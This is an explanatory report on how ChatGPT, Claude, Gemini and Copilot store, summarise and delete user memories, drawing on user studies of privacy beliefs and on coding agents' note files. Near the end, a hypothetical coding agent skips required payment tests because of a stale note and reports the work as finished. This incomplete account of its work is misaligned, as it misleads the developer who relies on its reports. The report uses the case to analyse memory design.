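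Finally, the team deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT had given the correct fact in 35.0% of its answers to specific questions before the team deleted the memories, and it still did so in 26.7% afterwards. Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero, even though the team could not find the option to delete all of its memories and had cleared its activity history instead. Copilot's rate only fell from 24.8% to 23.8%, but in the experiment with pasted text it fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The researchers don't explain these differences.

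Some of the correct answers after deletion could be guesses, since a few of the facts, such as gender, have few likely values. The team doesn't describe testing an account that had never received the facts, which would have shown how often an assistant guessed right. But guessing doesn't easily explain some of ChatGPT's answers, such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa. The experiment used two invented people and only free accounts, so the percentages may not hold for other users. It also can't show where the surviving facts were stored. ChatGPT may have had a second store that the delete button didn't reach, or the deletion may have needed more than two days to take effect.

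## Memory written in the background and shown in part, 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI stopped basing ChatGPT's memory on a list of saved notes and began relying on a stronger version of dreaming, the background process that writes and revises ChatGPT's description of the user. The first version only supplemented the notes, and OpenAI concedes that it was never good enough to work alone. The new version went first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, with other countries and cheaper plans to follow over the next few weeks.

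### How the description gets written

OpenAI describes dreaming only in outline. The process selects what to remember from past chats and updates saved memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

Users can open the memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a summary of the memories that dreaming has produced. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes it as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The software has therefore condensed the chats twice before the user reads anything, first into the synthesised memory and then into the summary.

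OpenAI uses examples to argue for the new system. In one, a diver asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the diver's camera, underwater housing and two models of flash, recommends a part for one flash and warns that it probably won't work with the other. In another example, someone back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open. Because of an out-of-date memory, ChatGPT suggests restaurants in Singapore, where it is five in the morning.

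OpenAI also tested three abilities, and The Decoder reports the scores. ChatGPT correctly used a relevant fact about the user in 41.5% of tests with the 2024 notes, 67.9% with the 2025 combination of notes and dreaming, and 82.8% with the new system. Its score for following the user's preferences and constraints rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. Its score on questions where the passage of time changes the right answer rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

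These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still failed to use the relevant fact in about one test in six. The score for preferences and constraints is more relevant to someone with a nut allergy, since OpenAI's example of a constraint is being vegetarian. ChatGPT failed more than a quarter of those tests. All three tests score the reply, so they don't show whether users can find out what ChatGPT has kept about them.

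### What the summary and Sources leave out

With the old list, users could read every saved note. OpenAI says on its memory help page that the summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers. The summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive subjects count as unsuitable, the summary could omit the details users would most want to check.

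In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Amanda Caswell argues that the new memory is harder to audit because ChatGPT infers some of it. People can quickly spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption can affect every later answer without their noticing. Caswell left the feature on and advised readers to check the summary now and then for errors. Checking is sensible, but it can't reveal a wrong assumption that the summary omits.

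In an experiment with invented users, Jarin and colleagues recovered far more facts from ChatGPT by asking specific questions than its memory page showed, which suggests that the gap could be large. They used free accounts in June and July 2026, just as OpenAI was extending the new system to free users, so the result may partly describe the old one.

A second display, called Sources, can appear below a reply when ChatGPT has used personal context. It may list a past chat, a saved memory, a file, an email or the user's custom instructions, which are standing directions written by the user. Depending on the source, the user may be able to open, correct or delete it, or mark it as not relevant. This partly addresses the complaint of the man in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' interviews that ChatGPT didn't show him which memory it had used.

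<br>

OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a reply. Links to shared conversations also leave Sources out. That protects the sender's privacy, but it means a friend who receives diet advice can't tell that ChatGPT based it on the sender's blood test.

The summary also has an option labelled "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, it reduces future references to a subject but does not delete any chat, file or email. That may be what someone wants after a bereavement, but a person who wanted the information gone could easily assume it had been deleted because ChatGPT stopped mentioning it. Another option, "Delete and turn off memory", deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but it also turns the whole feature off and leaves past chats in place.

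### A diagnosis in a deleted chat

Suppose that on 1 October 2026 a woman tells ChatGPT that she has coeliac disease and asks what she can eat. She uploads a lab report, which ChatGPT saves to Library, its store for users' files. She has connected her Gmail account, which contains a message from her clinic about the result. She uses a personal account, with memory and the setting "Improve the model for everyone" both on. On 8 October, she deletes the chat.

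| Where the diagnosis is | After she deletes the chat | What she would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | It leaves her account at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, by 7 November | Nothing |
| Saved memory, if ChatGPT wrote one | It stays | Delete the note; OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| Synthesised memory and memory summary | They may still include the diagnosis | Delete it from the summary and remove the other sources |
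| Lab report in Library | It stays | Delete the file |
| Clinic's email in Gmail | It stays, and ChatGPT can still reach it | Delete the email or disconnect Gmail |
| Training data | OpenAI may already have used the chat and the report | Turn the setting off, which protects only new conversations |

The 30-day limit for the transcript has the usual exceptions for security, legal duties and chats that OpenAI has already separated from her account. She couldn't find or delete a separated copy herself. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff could restore a deleted chat.

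The synthesised memory is the hardest part to predict. OpenAI gives no deadline for removing a detail from it after the user deletes one of the chats behind it. It tells users to remove the information from the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps, and says deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through the system. If she deletes the line about coeliac disease from the summary but leaves the lab report in Library, ChatGPT could learn the diagnosis again from the report. It is probably safest to remove the sources first, then check the summary more than once.

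Several of OpenAI's deletion periods last up to 30 days, so some of the facts that were still there after 48 hours in Jarin and colleagues' test might have disappeared by the end of that period.

The time limit for deleting the lab report depends on where the file is stored. When a project or custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a purpose) is deleted, OpenAI schedules its files for permanent deletion within 30 days. In its guidance for organisations, OpenAI says backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 more days, but it gives no separate figure there for a personal Library.

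OpenAI may use prompts, replies, images and files to improve its models when the user's setting allows it. If it had trained a model on her chat before 8 October, deleting the chat would not change that model. OpenAI's staff or contractors may also have read the chat. A limited number of them can look at users' content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters or improve models. Opting out of training rules out only their looking at it to improve models.

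### With memory off, or in a temporary chat

If she had switched memory off before the conversation, ChatGPT would not have added the diagnosis to its memory. This would not have changed the transcript, the Library file or the possible use for training. OpenAI also warns that if a user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history, so she would have had to delete the chat first to be sure of keeping the diagnosis out.

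The effect of switching memory off after the conversation would have depended on her settings, which vary between accounts. If an account has a "Reference chat history" switch, turning it off makes OpenAI schedule the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats themselves and any separate saved memories remain.

A temporary chat would have protected her better. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the conversation would have stayed out of her history and created no memories, and OpenAI would not have trained on it. OpenAI could have kept a copy for up to 30 days for safety. If she had used a custom GPT that sent her details to another company, that company could have kept them longer.

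Temporary chats also have two versions. A personalised one can use existing memories, custom instructions and plug-ins, while an unpersonalised one uses none of them. The user has to choose before sending the first message and can't switch later. Someone who assumes that every temporary chat starts blank could be surprised when ChatGPT mentions an old illness. That assumption would have been correct in 2024, when temporary chats used no memories.

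Saving the temporary chat would have removed most of its protection. It would have become a regular chat, which ChatGPT could use for memory and training if her settings allowed it, and ChatGPT might also have saved the lab report to Library. Even if she never saved the chat, a later regular chat could still find the clinic's email in Gmail, because a temporary chat only limits what ChatGPT keeps from that conversation.

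OpenAI makes one exception to all these settings. In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety, even when memory and personalisation are off.

### The same deletion in other assistants

Claude, Gemini and Copilot have different rules from these. The table shows how the companies describe their rules on their help and privacy pages. Copilot has separate personal and work versions.

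| Assistant | What the user can review | What deleting a chat does to memory | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A high-level summary, or the older list of notes | Saved memories stay; the user should also clear the summary and other sources | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude | A list of topics that the user can read, edit and delete | Memories made from the chat stay | Deleted chats go within 30 days, with exceptions |
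| Gemini | An editable memory summary, for eligible users | Gemini stops using that chat for personalisation | Chats go after 18 months by default; human-reviewed copies last up to three years |
| Copilot | Saved memories, which the user can delete singly or all at once | In the work version, details inferred from chats go once the user deletes every chat that contained them | Personal chat history lasts 18 months; the work version removes those details within seven days |

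Anthropic moved away from background synthesis at about the time OpenAI came to rely on it. Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that by August 2026 Claude was instead saving short files on separate topics during the conversation. Anthropic says the settings page lists everything Claude remembers, which is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes for its summary.

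The change also reversed how deleting a chat affects memory. Under the old system, Claude removed deleted conversations from its synthesised memory. Under the new one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memories made from a deleted chat remain until the user deletes them too. A user who had learned the old rule would now be wrong, except perhaps at a few Enterprise customers that may still have the old system.

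Claude, by contrast, wouldn't save the woman's diagnosis to memory by default, because it leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. The first time it leaves out such a detail, it shows a notice offering to turn sensitive memories on. If the user accepts, Claude shows a notice each time it saves one, and turning the setting off again removes the sensitive memories already saved. But the diagnosis would still be in the chat transcript, and Claude could retrieve it if the woman were a subscriber and asked it to search her past chats.

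Claude's pause option for memory works differently from ChatGPT's off switch. Anthropic says that when the user turns memory back on, Claude won't add conversations from the pause to it. A separate reset option permanently deletes everything Claude has saved to memory.

Gemini had no memory page when Jarin and colleagues tested it in the summer. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Google began rolling one out in November. The page sorts details into categories such as relationships, work and interests, lets users edit them, and keeps a history of changes. Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge also found it working on a free account elsewhere.

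People can use the page to read and correct Gemini's memory only if they leave on Keep Activity, a setting that saves their chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), that setting also lets Google use their activity to train its models, so people must choose between using the page and opting out of training. ChatGPT users faced a similar choice in 2023.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, tested the new page with a harmless fact. Ellis told Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that Ellis had two cats, and the summary recorded this in English. After Ellis told it to remove the fact, Gemini could no longer give the number of cats, but it still referred to a change to the memory summary about cats. If the fact were a medical diagnosis, such a trace could reveal nearly as much as the original entry. This was one informal test, and it doesn't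 show where Gemini had kept the trace.

Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want to stop Gemini from using it for personalisation, which is close to what many people would expect. Its rule for connected apps is less intuitive, because Google warns that if the woman deleted the clinic's email from Gmail, her experience in Gemini might not change until days later.

The work version of Microsoft's Copilot can draw details about a user from saved memories or from what it has inferred from past chats. Microsoft tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete the saved memory and then turn off personalisation from chat history, which deletes everything Copilot has inferred from earlier chats. Users can instead remove a single inference by deleting every chat where the information came up, and Microsoft then removes it within seven days. Microsoft also warns that turning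 off saved memories doesn't delete the existing ones.

Microsoft says that Copilot's memories of chats don't follow the deletion schedule a company sets for the chats themselves, and that administrators have no equivalent control for memories. If a company sets chats to delete after three months, its staff might wrongly assume that the memories are deleted then too.

### Stored and used are different things

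Even a company that wanted to show users everything would have to decide whether that means all the information the system has stored or only what affected a particular reply. The two lists can be very different, because stored information can affect a reply only if the software puts it in the context window.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, measured how often this happens. They were studying how a system should decide which memories to keep, and they wrote the value of a stored memory as a product of two terms:

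U(m | q, c) = P(m ∈ R | q, c) × U_R(m | q, c)

Here m is the memory, q is the user's question, c is the surrounding circumstances, and R is the set of memories the software retrieves. P is the probability that R includes m. U_R is how much m improves the answer when it is retrieved, compared with the same context with another memory in its place. U is the value of storing m.

If including a note about a nut allergy raises the chance of a safe recipe from 60% to 100%, U_R is 0.4. If the software retrieves the note for half of all recipe requests, P is 0.5 and storing the note is worth 0.2 on average. If the software never retrieves it, P is zero and storing it is worth nothing, however important the note would have been.

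The researchers tested this with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about details in long chat histories. The average store held 487 memories, and the software could show the model six of them. Correct answers to the main set of questions depended on 113 memories. The software never retrieved 61 of them (54%), almost never retrieved another six, and retrieved 37 of them more than 80% of the time. Most of these memories were therefore either nearly always available to the model or nearly always missing.

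On LoCoMo, a second benchmark, the software missed 67% of the necessary memories. Mem0, a memory system that developers already use in real products, missed 28%. Retrieving more memories at a time helped, but the software would have had to retrieve 138 of the 291 memories in an average store to recover half of what Mem0 had missed.

On LongMemEval, retrieving only some of the necessary memories helped little. The model scored about 0.2 for correctness unless the software retrieved all of them, in which case it scored 0.73.

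The 54% doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT. Benchmark questions are designed to depend on old details, and six memories is a tight limit. A synthesised memory may avoid some of these failures because it condenses many chats into a short text, which leaves the software less to search through, but condensing can also lose details altogether. OpenAI's 82.8% came from a different test, so the two numbers don't contradict each other.

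Users can't easily tell what a system has stored by watching its replies. If a user deletes a saved memory and the next reply is the same as before, the memory may have been irrelevant, or the software may never have retrieved it. When Behnam and Wang randomly removed memories from the store, the retrieved text stayed the same 52% of the time, and in those cases the removal couldn't have affected the answer.

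A complete list of stored memories would therefore include many that rarely affect anything, and it might also be confusing. Across 55 chat histories, Mem0 made 11,651 additions and no updates or deletions, so contradictory facts accumulated. A complete list would include all of them without showing which one the assistant would act on.

An exact version of Sources would be even harder. The product can record which text it placed in the context window, but that record doesn't show which parts changed the reply. Testing that would require generating the reply several times with and without each item, because a model's answers vary. In one of Behnam and Wang's examples, it takes 90 rounds of questions for each of 32 memories to appear five or six times. Companies are unlikely to do that for every routine request.

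Another difficulty is that dreaming can produce a memory with no single source. A phrase such as "careful about food since her illness" might come from four chats and a lab report.

A product could still show every piece of stored text it placed in the context window, without identifying which pieces affected the answer. The woman with coeliac disease might see a long list with some irrelevant entries, but she could check whether her diagnosis was on it.

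## What users believed about memory and its controls in 2026

The donated archives showed what ChatGPT had saved about people, but not whether those people expected it. For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from diverse backgrounds about the memory feature. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them.

### A perfect memory with unwelcome contents

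Participants thought ChatGPT's memory differed from a person's in four main ways: it did not forget, held more detail, was more accurate, and had no emotions. They also thought that being remembered, whether by a person or by ChatGPT, helps to build a relationship.

"Never forgets" is too generous a description of ChatGPT's replies, since even the 2026 version of memory sometimes failed to use relevant facts in OpenAI's own tests. The phrase better describes the company's storage, where a transcript normally stays word for word until the user deletes it.

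People who thought ChatGPT never forgot were still surprised by what it had kept, and there are several possible reasons. They may have known it had a good memory but been unprepared to read a particular sentence about themselves. They may also have expected it to keep only what they had asked it to, although Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote most of its notes without being asked. Or they may have concluded that it never forgot only after seeing what it had kept.

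Participants in Chen and colleagues' study wanted memory to be easier to see and reach, more transparent, and more under their control. But people can mean quite different things by control. One AI companion user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wanted the companion to ask before using a memory. Another wanted to edit the stored memories and mark some as wrong or out of date, but did not mention being asked each time.

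Jarin and colleagues cite "Relational gains, privacy strains," which is almost certainly the same study as *AI Never Forgets*, so counting them as separate evidence would be a mistake. Both are 17-page papers about ChatGPT's memory feature by the same four researchers at the same 2026 conference.

### Why people preferred a delete button

People who talk to chatbots about their feelings rated deletion above most other protections in a survey reported in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). To identify the controls that chatbots offer, the team found 344 suitable apps in Apple's App Store in August and September 2025 and examined 87 of them. They started with the most popular apps and stopped after two random batches in a row added no new controls. This gave them nine controls to test.

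They then surveyed 354 adults in the United States who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. About three quarters used ChatGPT for this. Each person read four short scenarios about a new chatbot that offered one of the controls. After each scenario, participants rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they expected it to be, on a scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase" compared with not having the control.

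The odds ratios in the table compare each control's ratings with those for deleting a conversation. A ratio below 1 means the control got lower ratings than deletion, and "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Control | Willingness to use | Felt protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 (n.s.) | 1.11 (n.s.) | 0.74 (n.s.) |
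| Anonymous chat, left out of the history | 0.71 (n.s.) | 0.62 | 0.81 (n.s.) |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Choose whether chats are private or shareable | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 (n.s.) |
| Require a second proof of identity at login | 0.40 | 1.05 (n.s.) | 0.57 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process chats only on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

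Someone with a 50% chance of rating deletion above a certain point on the willingness scale would have about a 29% chance of rating the memory switch above that point (an odds ratio of 0.40) and a 20% chance of rating on-device processing above it.

The odds ratios compare each control with deletion, so a ratio below 1 does not mean that a control put people off. The training opt-out, at 0.31, could still have made people somewhat more willing to use a chatbot. Kwesi and colleagues write that the memory switch harmed people's sense of protection, but these ratios can't show that. A difference that is not significant also doesn't mean that two controls were equally popular. For anonymous chat, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was roughly 0.47 to 1.08, which fits anything from considerably less willingness than with deletion to slightly more.

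The memory switch scored poorly on willingness and protection but about as well as deletion on helpfulness. Written comments suggest that some participants were rating memory itself, not the ability to turn it off. One thought enabling memory would slightly reduce the protection. Another felt heard "because the chatbot has access to a backstory". In all, 114 people valued the continuity memory provides, and one compared using a chatbot without it to seeing a new therapist every time.

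Something similar happened with the training opt-out. Many participants had not thought about companies training on their conversations until they read the vignette, so they weren't simply comparing a chatbot that let them opt out with one that didn't, as intended. In that comparison, the opt-out could only have helped. One person feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". A company that offers such a control may therefore seem less trustworthy than one that trains on chats without mentioning it.

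Others didn't understand the controls. One person wasn't sure whether training would affect "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", a confusion that also came up in the 2023 interviews. About a fifth of those who would have seen the vignette on on-device processing, 33 people, expressed confusion about it. One thought it let users continue a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who understood it expected a chatbot without the cloud to be less intelligent.

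People may also have preferred the controls they already knew. Of those who read about deleting a conversation, 46% had used that control for emotional conversations, compared with 14% for the training opt-out and 4% for on-device processing. But Kwesi and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings between people who had used a control and people who had not.

Although the vignettes told people to assume that each control worked "exactly as described", 121 of the 354 participants (34%) doubted that the controls would work as promised. Fifty-nine thought no control could give them meaningful protection. But 116 said that controls, especially deletion, would let them be more honest with a chatbot, though 40 of these also had doubts. One of the 40 wrote that their secrets could stay secret, then added, "I do not know if I actually believe this is true."

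### What the vignettes leave out

The survey measured how people responded to a vignette in which deleting a conversation removed it permanently. OpenAI warns that in ChatGPT, a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted. Participants who knew this might have rated deletion lower, or they might still have liked it for other reasons. Some people wanted to delete old conversations to avoid rereading about their worst days, and a copy left on a server matters less for that purpose.

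The survey also asked people to imagine using a chatbot for anxiety and recorded no real conversations. It therefore can't show whether people in distress would look for a delete button, use it, or reveal more because they had it.

The survey may also have made users look better informed than they are. Each vignette explained the control, and participants then had to pick the right definition from a list. The team excluded anyone who failed this test twice or more. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it would also have removed some of the most confused participants. The sample also left out people who avoid chatbots, some of them perhaps because they distrust the controls.

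### Expecting the company to keep a copy

Distrust of deletion was more common among people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, including pregnancy, contraception and abortion. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 such people (14 women and four non-binary people). Half the participants lived in states that banned abortion. The team deliberately included people with both low and high concern about privacy.

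Fifteen of the 18 believed that the company would probably keep copies of their data in its internal systems after they deleted it. How accurate this was depends on the company, the date and how long they thought the copies would last. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but the 2025 court order made it keep many for much longer. "They keep copies" can mean for a few weeks or forever, which would justify different decisions about what to share.

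Participants were much less sure how to delete anything. They suggested using the settings, contacting customer support, deleting the whole account, closing the browser, or asking the chatbot. One Copilot user imagined typing "Delete" as a prompt, but would not have been very confident that it had worked. People can ask some assistants to forget a remembered detail, but this leaves the transcript in place, and the assistant may say it has deleted something when it hasn't. Closing the browser deletes nothing from the company's servers.

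Only six participants had ever deleted a chatbot conversation, some of them just to tidy up. The interviewers asked the others hypothetical questions, so many of these answers may be guesses made on the spot rather than beliefs people had acted on.

One participant shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot treated them as one user and revealed the partner's health information. The participant found this funny, but another person might not. The disclosure could have happened even if both people trusted the company and understood how its servers work.

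### A forgetful assistant and a company that keeps everything

In 2024, only five of the 40 Chinese users in one set of interviews showed that they understood ChatGPT's memory across chats. Zaman and Hoque also cite earlier research in which users expected what they said to stay inside one conversation. By 2026, Chen and colleagues' participants were describing ChatGPT as unforgetful, and most of Kaleva and colleagues' participants did not trust deletion. These findings may suggest, but do not establish, that people once expected chatbots to forget and have now learned that chatbots remember.

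Users had probably learned more about memory by 2026, since far more people had used it and ChatGPT had begun to draw on whole chat histories. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects the software that ChatGPT helps people build, found that 15 of its 20 participants knew information could pass from one ChatGPT conversation to another. Twelve were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat, so at least three knew that information could cross chats but didn't know the names of the features involved.

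But the gap between five in 40 and 15 in 20 does not measure change, because the researchers asked different questions of different kinds of people. The earlier participants were mostly young people in China, some of whom may not have had the feature. The later ones had joined a study about software and personalisation, and 17 of the 20 already knew that ChatGPT could personalise its replies. No team has asked comparable groups the same question before and after the change.

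Doubts about deletion are older than chatbots. Some participants in Murillo and colleagues' 2018 study thought complete deletion was impossible. A participant in the chatbot survey explained their distrust by saying they could delete their Facebook account but couldn't make Facebook delete its copy. People who have long distrusted deletion on social media may have applied that distrust to chatbots without learning anything about how chatbots work.

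The findings are also consistent if people think separately about what a chatbot remembers and what the company stores. Someone can expect a new chat to start without any information about them and still expect the company to keep every word, as was the case with ChatGPT before saved memory. This person might say both that ChatGPT doesn't remember them and that their secrets aren't safe with OpenAI.

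Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant* reports interviews with long-term users of AI companions. They often felt that what they told a companion was held within the relationship, much as a friend keeps a confidence, and not just sent to a database. They may have known about the database too, since a person can know that a company runs the service and still feel, while typing, that they are confiding in someone.

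This seems to be the best explanation of the existing evidence, but the interviews were not designed to test it. A survey could test it by asking each person three separate questions: whether a new chat can use what they said, whether the company has a copy, and whether a future model might learn from it.

### Saying less

Fifteen of the 18 people in the reproductive health interviews said they had held back information such as their names, ages or medical details. One had wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but said, "I didn't because I didn't want to share that." Another avoided giving her age, location and menstrual cycle length, and accepted that she would get general answers.

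Chinese ChatGPT users described similar tactics in interviews with Zhang, Ma and colleagues: they withheld or disguised details, or refused to use memory at all. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 14 participants reviewed their saved memories, and some said they might be more selective about what they told ChatGPT in future, but nobody checked whether they were.

Someone in a state that bans abortion may be right not to ask a chatbot about it if the company keeps a copy and a court might demand it. Six of the nine participants from such states said they would not ask, mainly because of the legal risk. One thought people there should assume that their data were "going straight to the authorities". A court can order a company to hand over particular records, but that doesn't mean the company forwards every question. Someone who believes it does has more reason not to ask, and could miss medical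 information they need.

If a person leaves out a symptom or a medicine to keep it out of the company's records, the chatbot's advice may be worse. This could do considerable harm, because ten of the 18 had made health decisions based partly on a chatbot's answers, including booking appointments, changing birth control and managing symptoms during an abortion at home. None of the interview studies compared the answers people got with those they would have got by saying more.

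Most participants used the chatbots even though they distrusted deletion. Fifteen of the 18 expected copies to survive, and 15 were comfortable or neutral about seeking sexual and reproductive health information from the chatbots, so at least 12 belonged to both groups. Eleven disclosed personal details, so at least eight revealed some things and held back others. Only three had actively used the chatbots' privacy and security settings. Some participants thought the topic was not sensitive, some trusted the company, and others were resigned to the risk.

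### Saying more

Other beliefs could lead people to share too much. If deletion makes people feel free to be honest, as a third of the chatbot survey's participants suggested, those who don't know about the separate memory may reveal things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Brandimarte and colleagues' experiments, which measured what students disclosed, make this plausible. For chatbots, the only evidence so far that the delete button has this effect is people's predictions about their own behavior.

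Feeling remembered could also encourage people to disclose more, whatever they believe about storage. Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* that when people felt an AI had remembered them in one session, they tended to disclose more deeply in the next. This is a correlation, and people who enjoyed the conversations might have both noticed the AI's memory more and opened up more.

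In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) studied 21 chatbot users in the United States. Most did not think AI could share their feelings or care about them as people do, but they said that a chatbot's detailed understanding of their situation still led them to reveal more sensitive information. Reminding users that a chatbot is only a machine might therefore do little to discourage such disclosure. The study included only people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot, and it relied on their own reports of what they disclosed.

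The strongest evidence about behaviour comes from a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot received a summary of the earlier sessions for one group, a summary of a survey each person had filled in beforehand for another, and nothing for the control group. Participants learned which version they had used only after the study ended.

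People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions did not report more intimate conversations than the control group. But the amount of personal information in their messages, as counted by software, rose faster, by about 0.25 pieces per session compared with 0.16 for the control group. Across the five days, the averages were 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (adjusted *p* = 0.052).

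The effect is small, and the analysis of the count was exploratory, with no correction for the many outcomes tested. The trial also tested the effect of a chatbot that remembers, and did not measure what users believe about its memory. Still, if people can disclose more without noticing, interviews and surveys will miss some of that disclosure, even when people sincerely report being careful with a chatbot.

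### Starting again in a new chat

Opening a new chat is a way to control memory without using the settings, and it worked well before ChatGPT began carrying information between chats. *Before Bringing It Up* treats users' attempts to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of what they expect an AI companion to leave behind. A person who closes a chat after arguing with a companion may not want the argument carried into the next chat.

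When memory is on, a new chat may not give users an independent second opinion. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are thinking of leaving their job, and it encourages them. They then ask again in a new chat, leaving out what they said before. If the assistant has stored a note that they are unhappy at work and planning to resign, its second answer may be based partly on the first conversation. The person may take the agreement between the two answers as a sign that the advice is sound. An unpersonalised temporary chat would be a better test, though both answers would still come from the same model.

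An assistant can also forget things that users expect it to remember. For a student thesis at Leiden University, Danisan interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, about times when the chatbot forgot personal information they had shared and how they carried on afterwards. Repeating the forgotten fact usually fixes the current conversation, but doesn't guarantee that the assistant will have it next time. It can also leave another copy of the fact in the chat history, which the user may later want to delete.

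## Agents that keep working notes, and the people who supervise them

Agents depend on stored notes more than chatbots do, because one programming job may take days and many sessions. Most evidence about how people supervise these notes concerns coding agents, which read, write and run the files of a software project.

### What an agent keeps, and who can read it

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One consists of instruction files named CLAUDE.md, in which users write rules such as which tests to run before saving a change. An organisation, a user and a project can each have one, and the software joins them together and loads them at the start of every session. If two rules contradict each other, the agent may pick one arbitrarily. Even without a contradiction, it may fail to follow a rule, because the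 files are only text in its context window.

Claude Code also writes notes for itself, a feature called auto memory that is on by default. The notes cover things like build commands, lessons from debugging and the user's preferences. Every session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The agent opens longer notes on particular topics when it needs them. These files are all plain text on the user's computer, and typing /memory in a session lists the instruction files in use and links to the notes folder.

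If the user has turned the feature on, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes notes in the background after a conversation has been idle for a while. Users can inspect the files, but OpenAI's *Memories* advises against relying on hand edits as the main means of control and recommends keeping firm rules in a separate instruction file, AGENTS.md. An add-on described in OpenAI's *Chronicle* makes further notes from captures of the user's screen. Users can edit or delete these notes.

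Agents also leave records of past work, such as transcripts and task lists. In one experiment with long-running agents, Anthropic had one agent break a job into a task list and another work through it, handing files from session to session. Companies that build agents on Anthropic's platform can give them memory stores, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says the platform keeps a version of every change. A process that Anthropic, like OpenAI, calls dreaming can go through past sessions and reorganise a store. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the developer decides whether the store is updated automatically or only after a person reviews the changes.

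| What the agent keeps | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | Usually the user, a colleague or the organisation | The user |
| Claude Code's auto memory | The agent | The user, who can also edit it |
| Codex memories | A background process | The user, though OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
| Memory stores on Anthropic's platform | The agent, the developer or dreaming | The developer; the agent's end users only if the developer gives them access |

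These tools can show which files the agent loaded, but not which line it followed.

### How an old note survives a correction

Suppose that a developer's payment server is down one day in March, so she tells her agent to skip the payment tests.

1. The agent saves a note, "Skip the payment tests", without the date or the reason.
2. The server is working again the next morning, but nobody edits the note.
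3. In June, she asks the agent to change how the shop calculates refunds. The software loads the note, and the agent skips the payment tests and reports that the work is finished.
4. A customer gets the wrong refund. She assumes the model was careless and tells it to fix the code and run the tests, which it does.
5. The next session starts with the same note.

The skipped tests could have had other causes. The agent might have wrongly inferred that the tests were irrelevant, followed one of two contradictory rules, or failed to follow a correct rule. Each cause would have produced the same result but required a different remedy. A clearer request might prevent a bad inference, but it won't remove an old note. If the agent is failing to follow a correct rule, she may need an automatic check that runs regardless of what the agent does.

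To choose between these remedies, she has to know which entry the agent was using, not just that it has a memory. Her correction may make the cause harder to find, because the rest of the June session goes well and the problem seems fixed. If the agent also saves her new instruction, its memory will contain two contradictory notes.

### What developers knew about their agents' notes

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar experience, reported by a developer whose agent had ignored something the developer had set up. When asked why, the agent apologised and promised to fix it. "Then it made the same mistake again."

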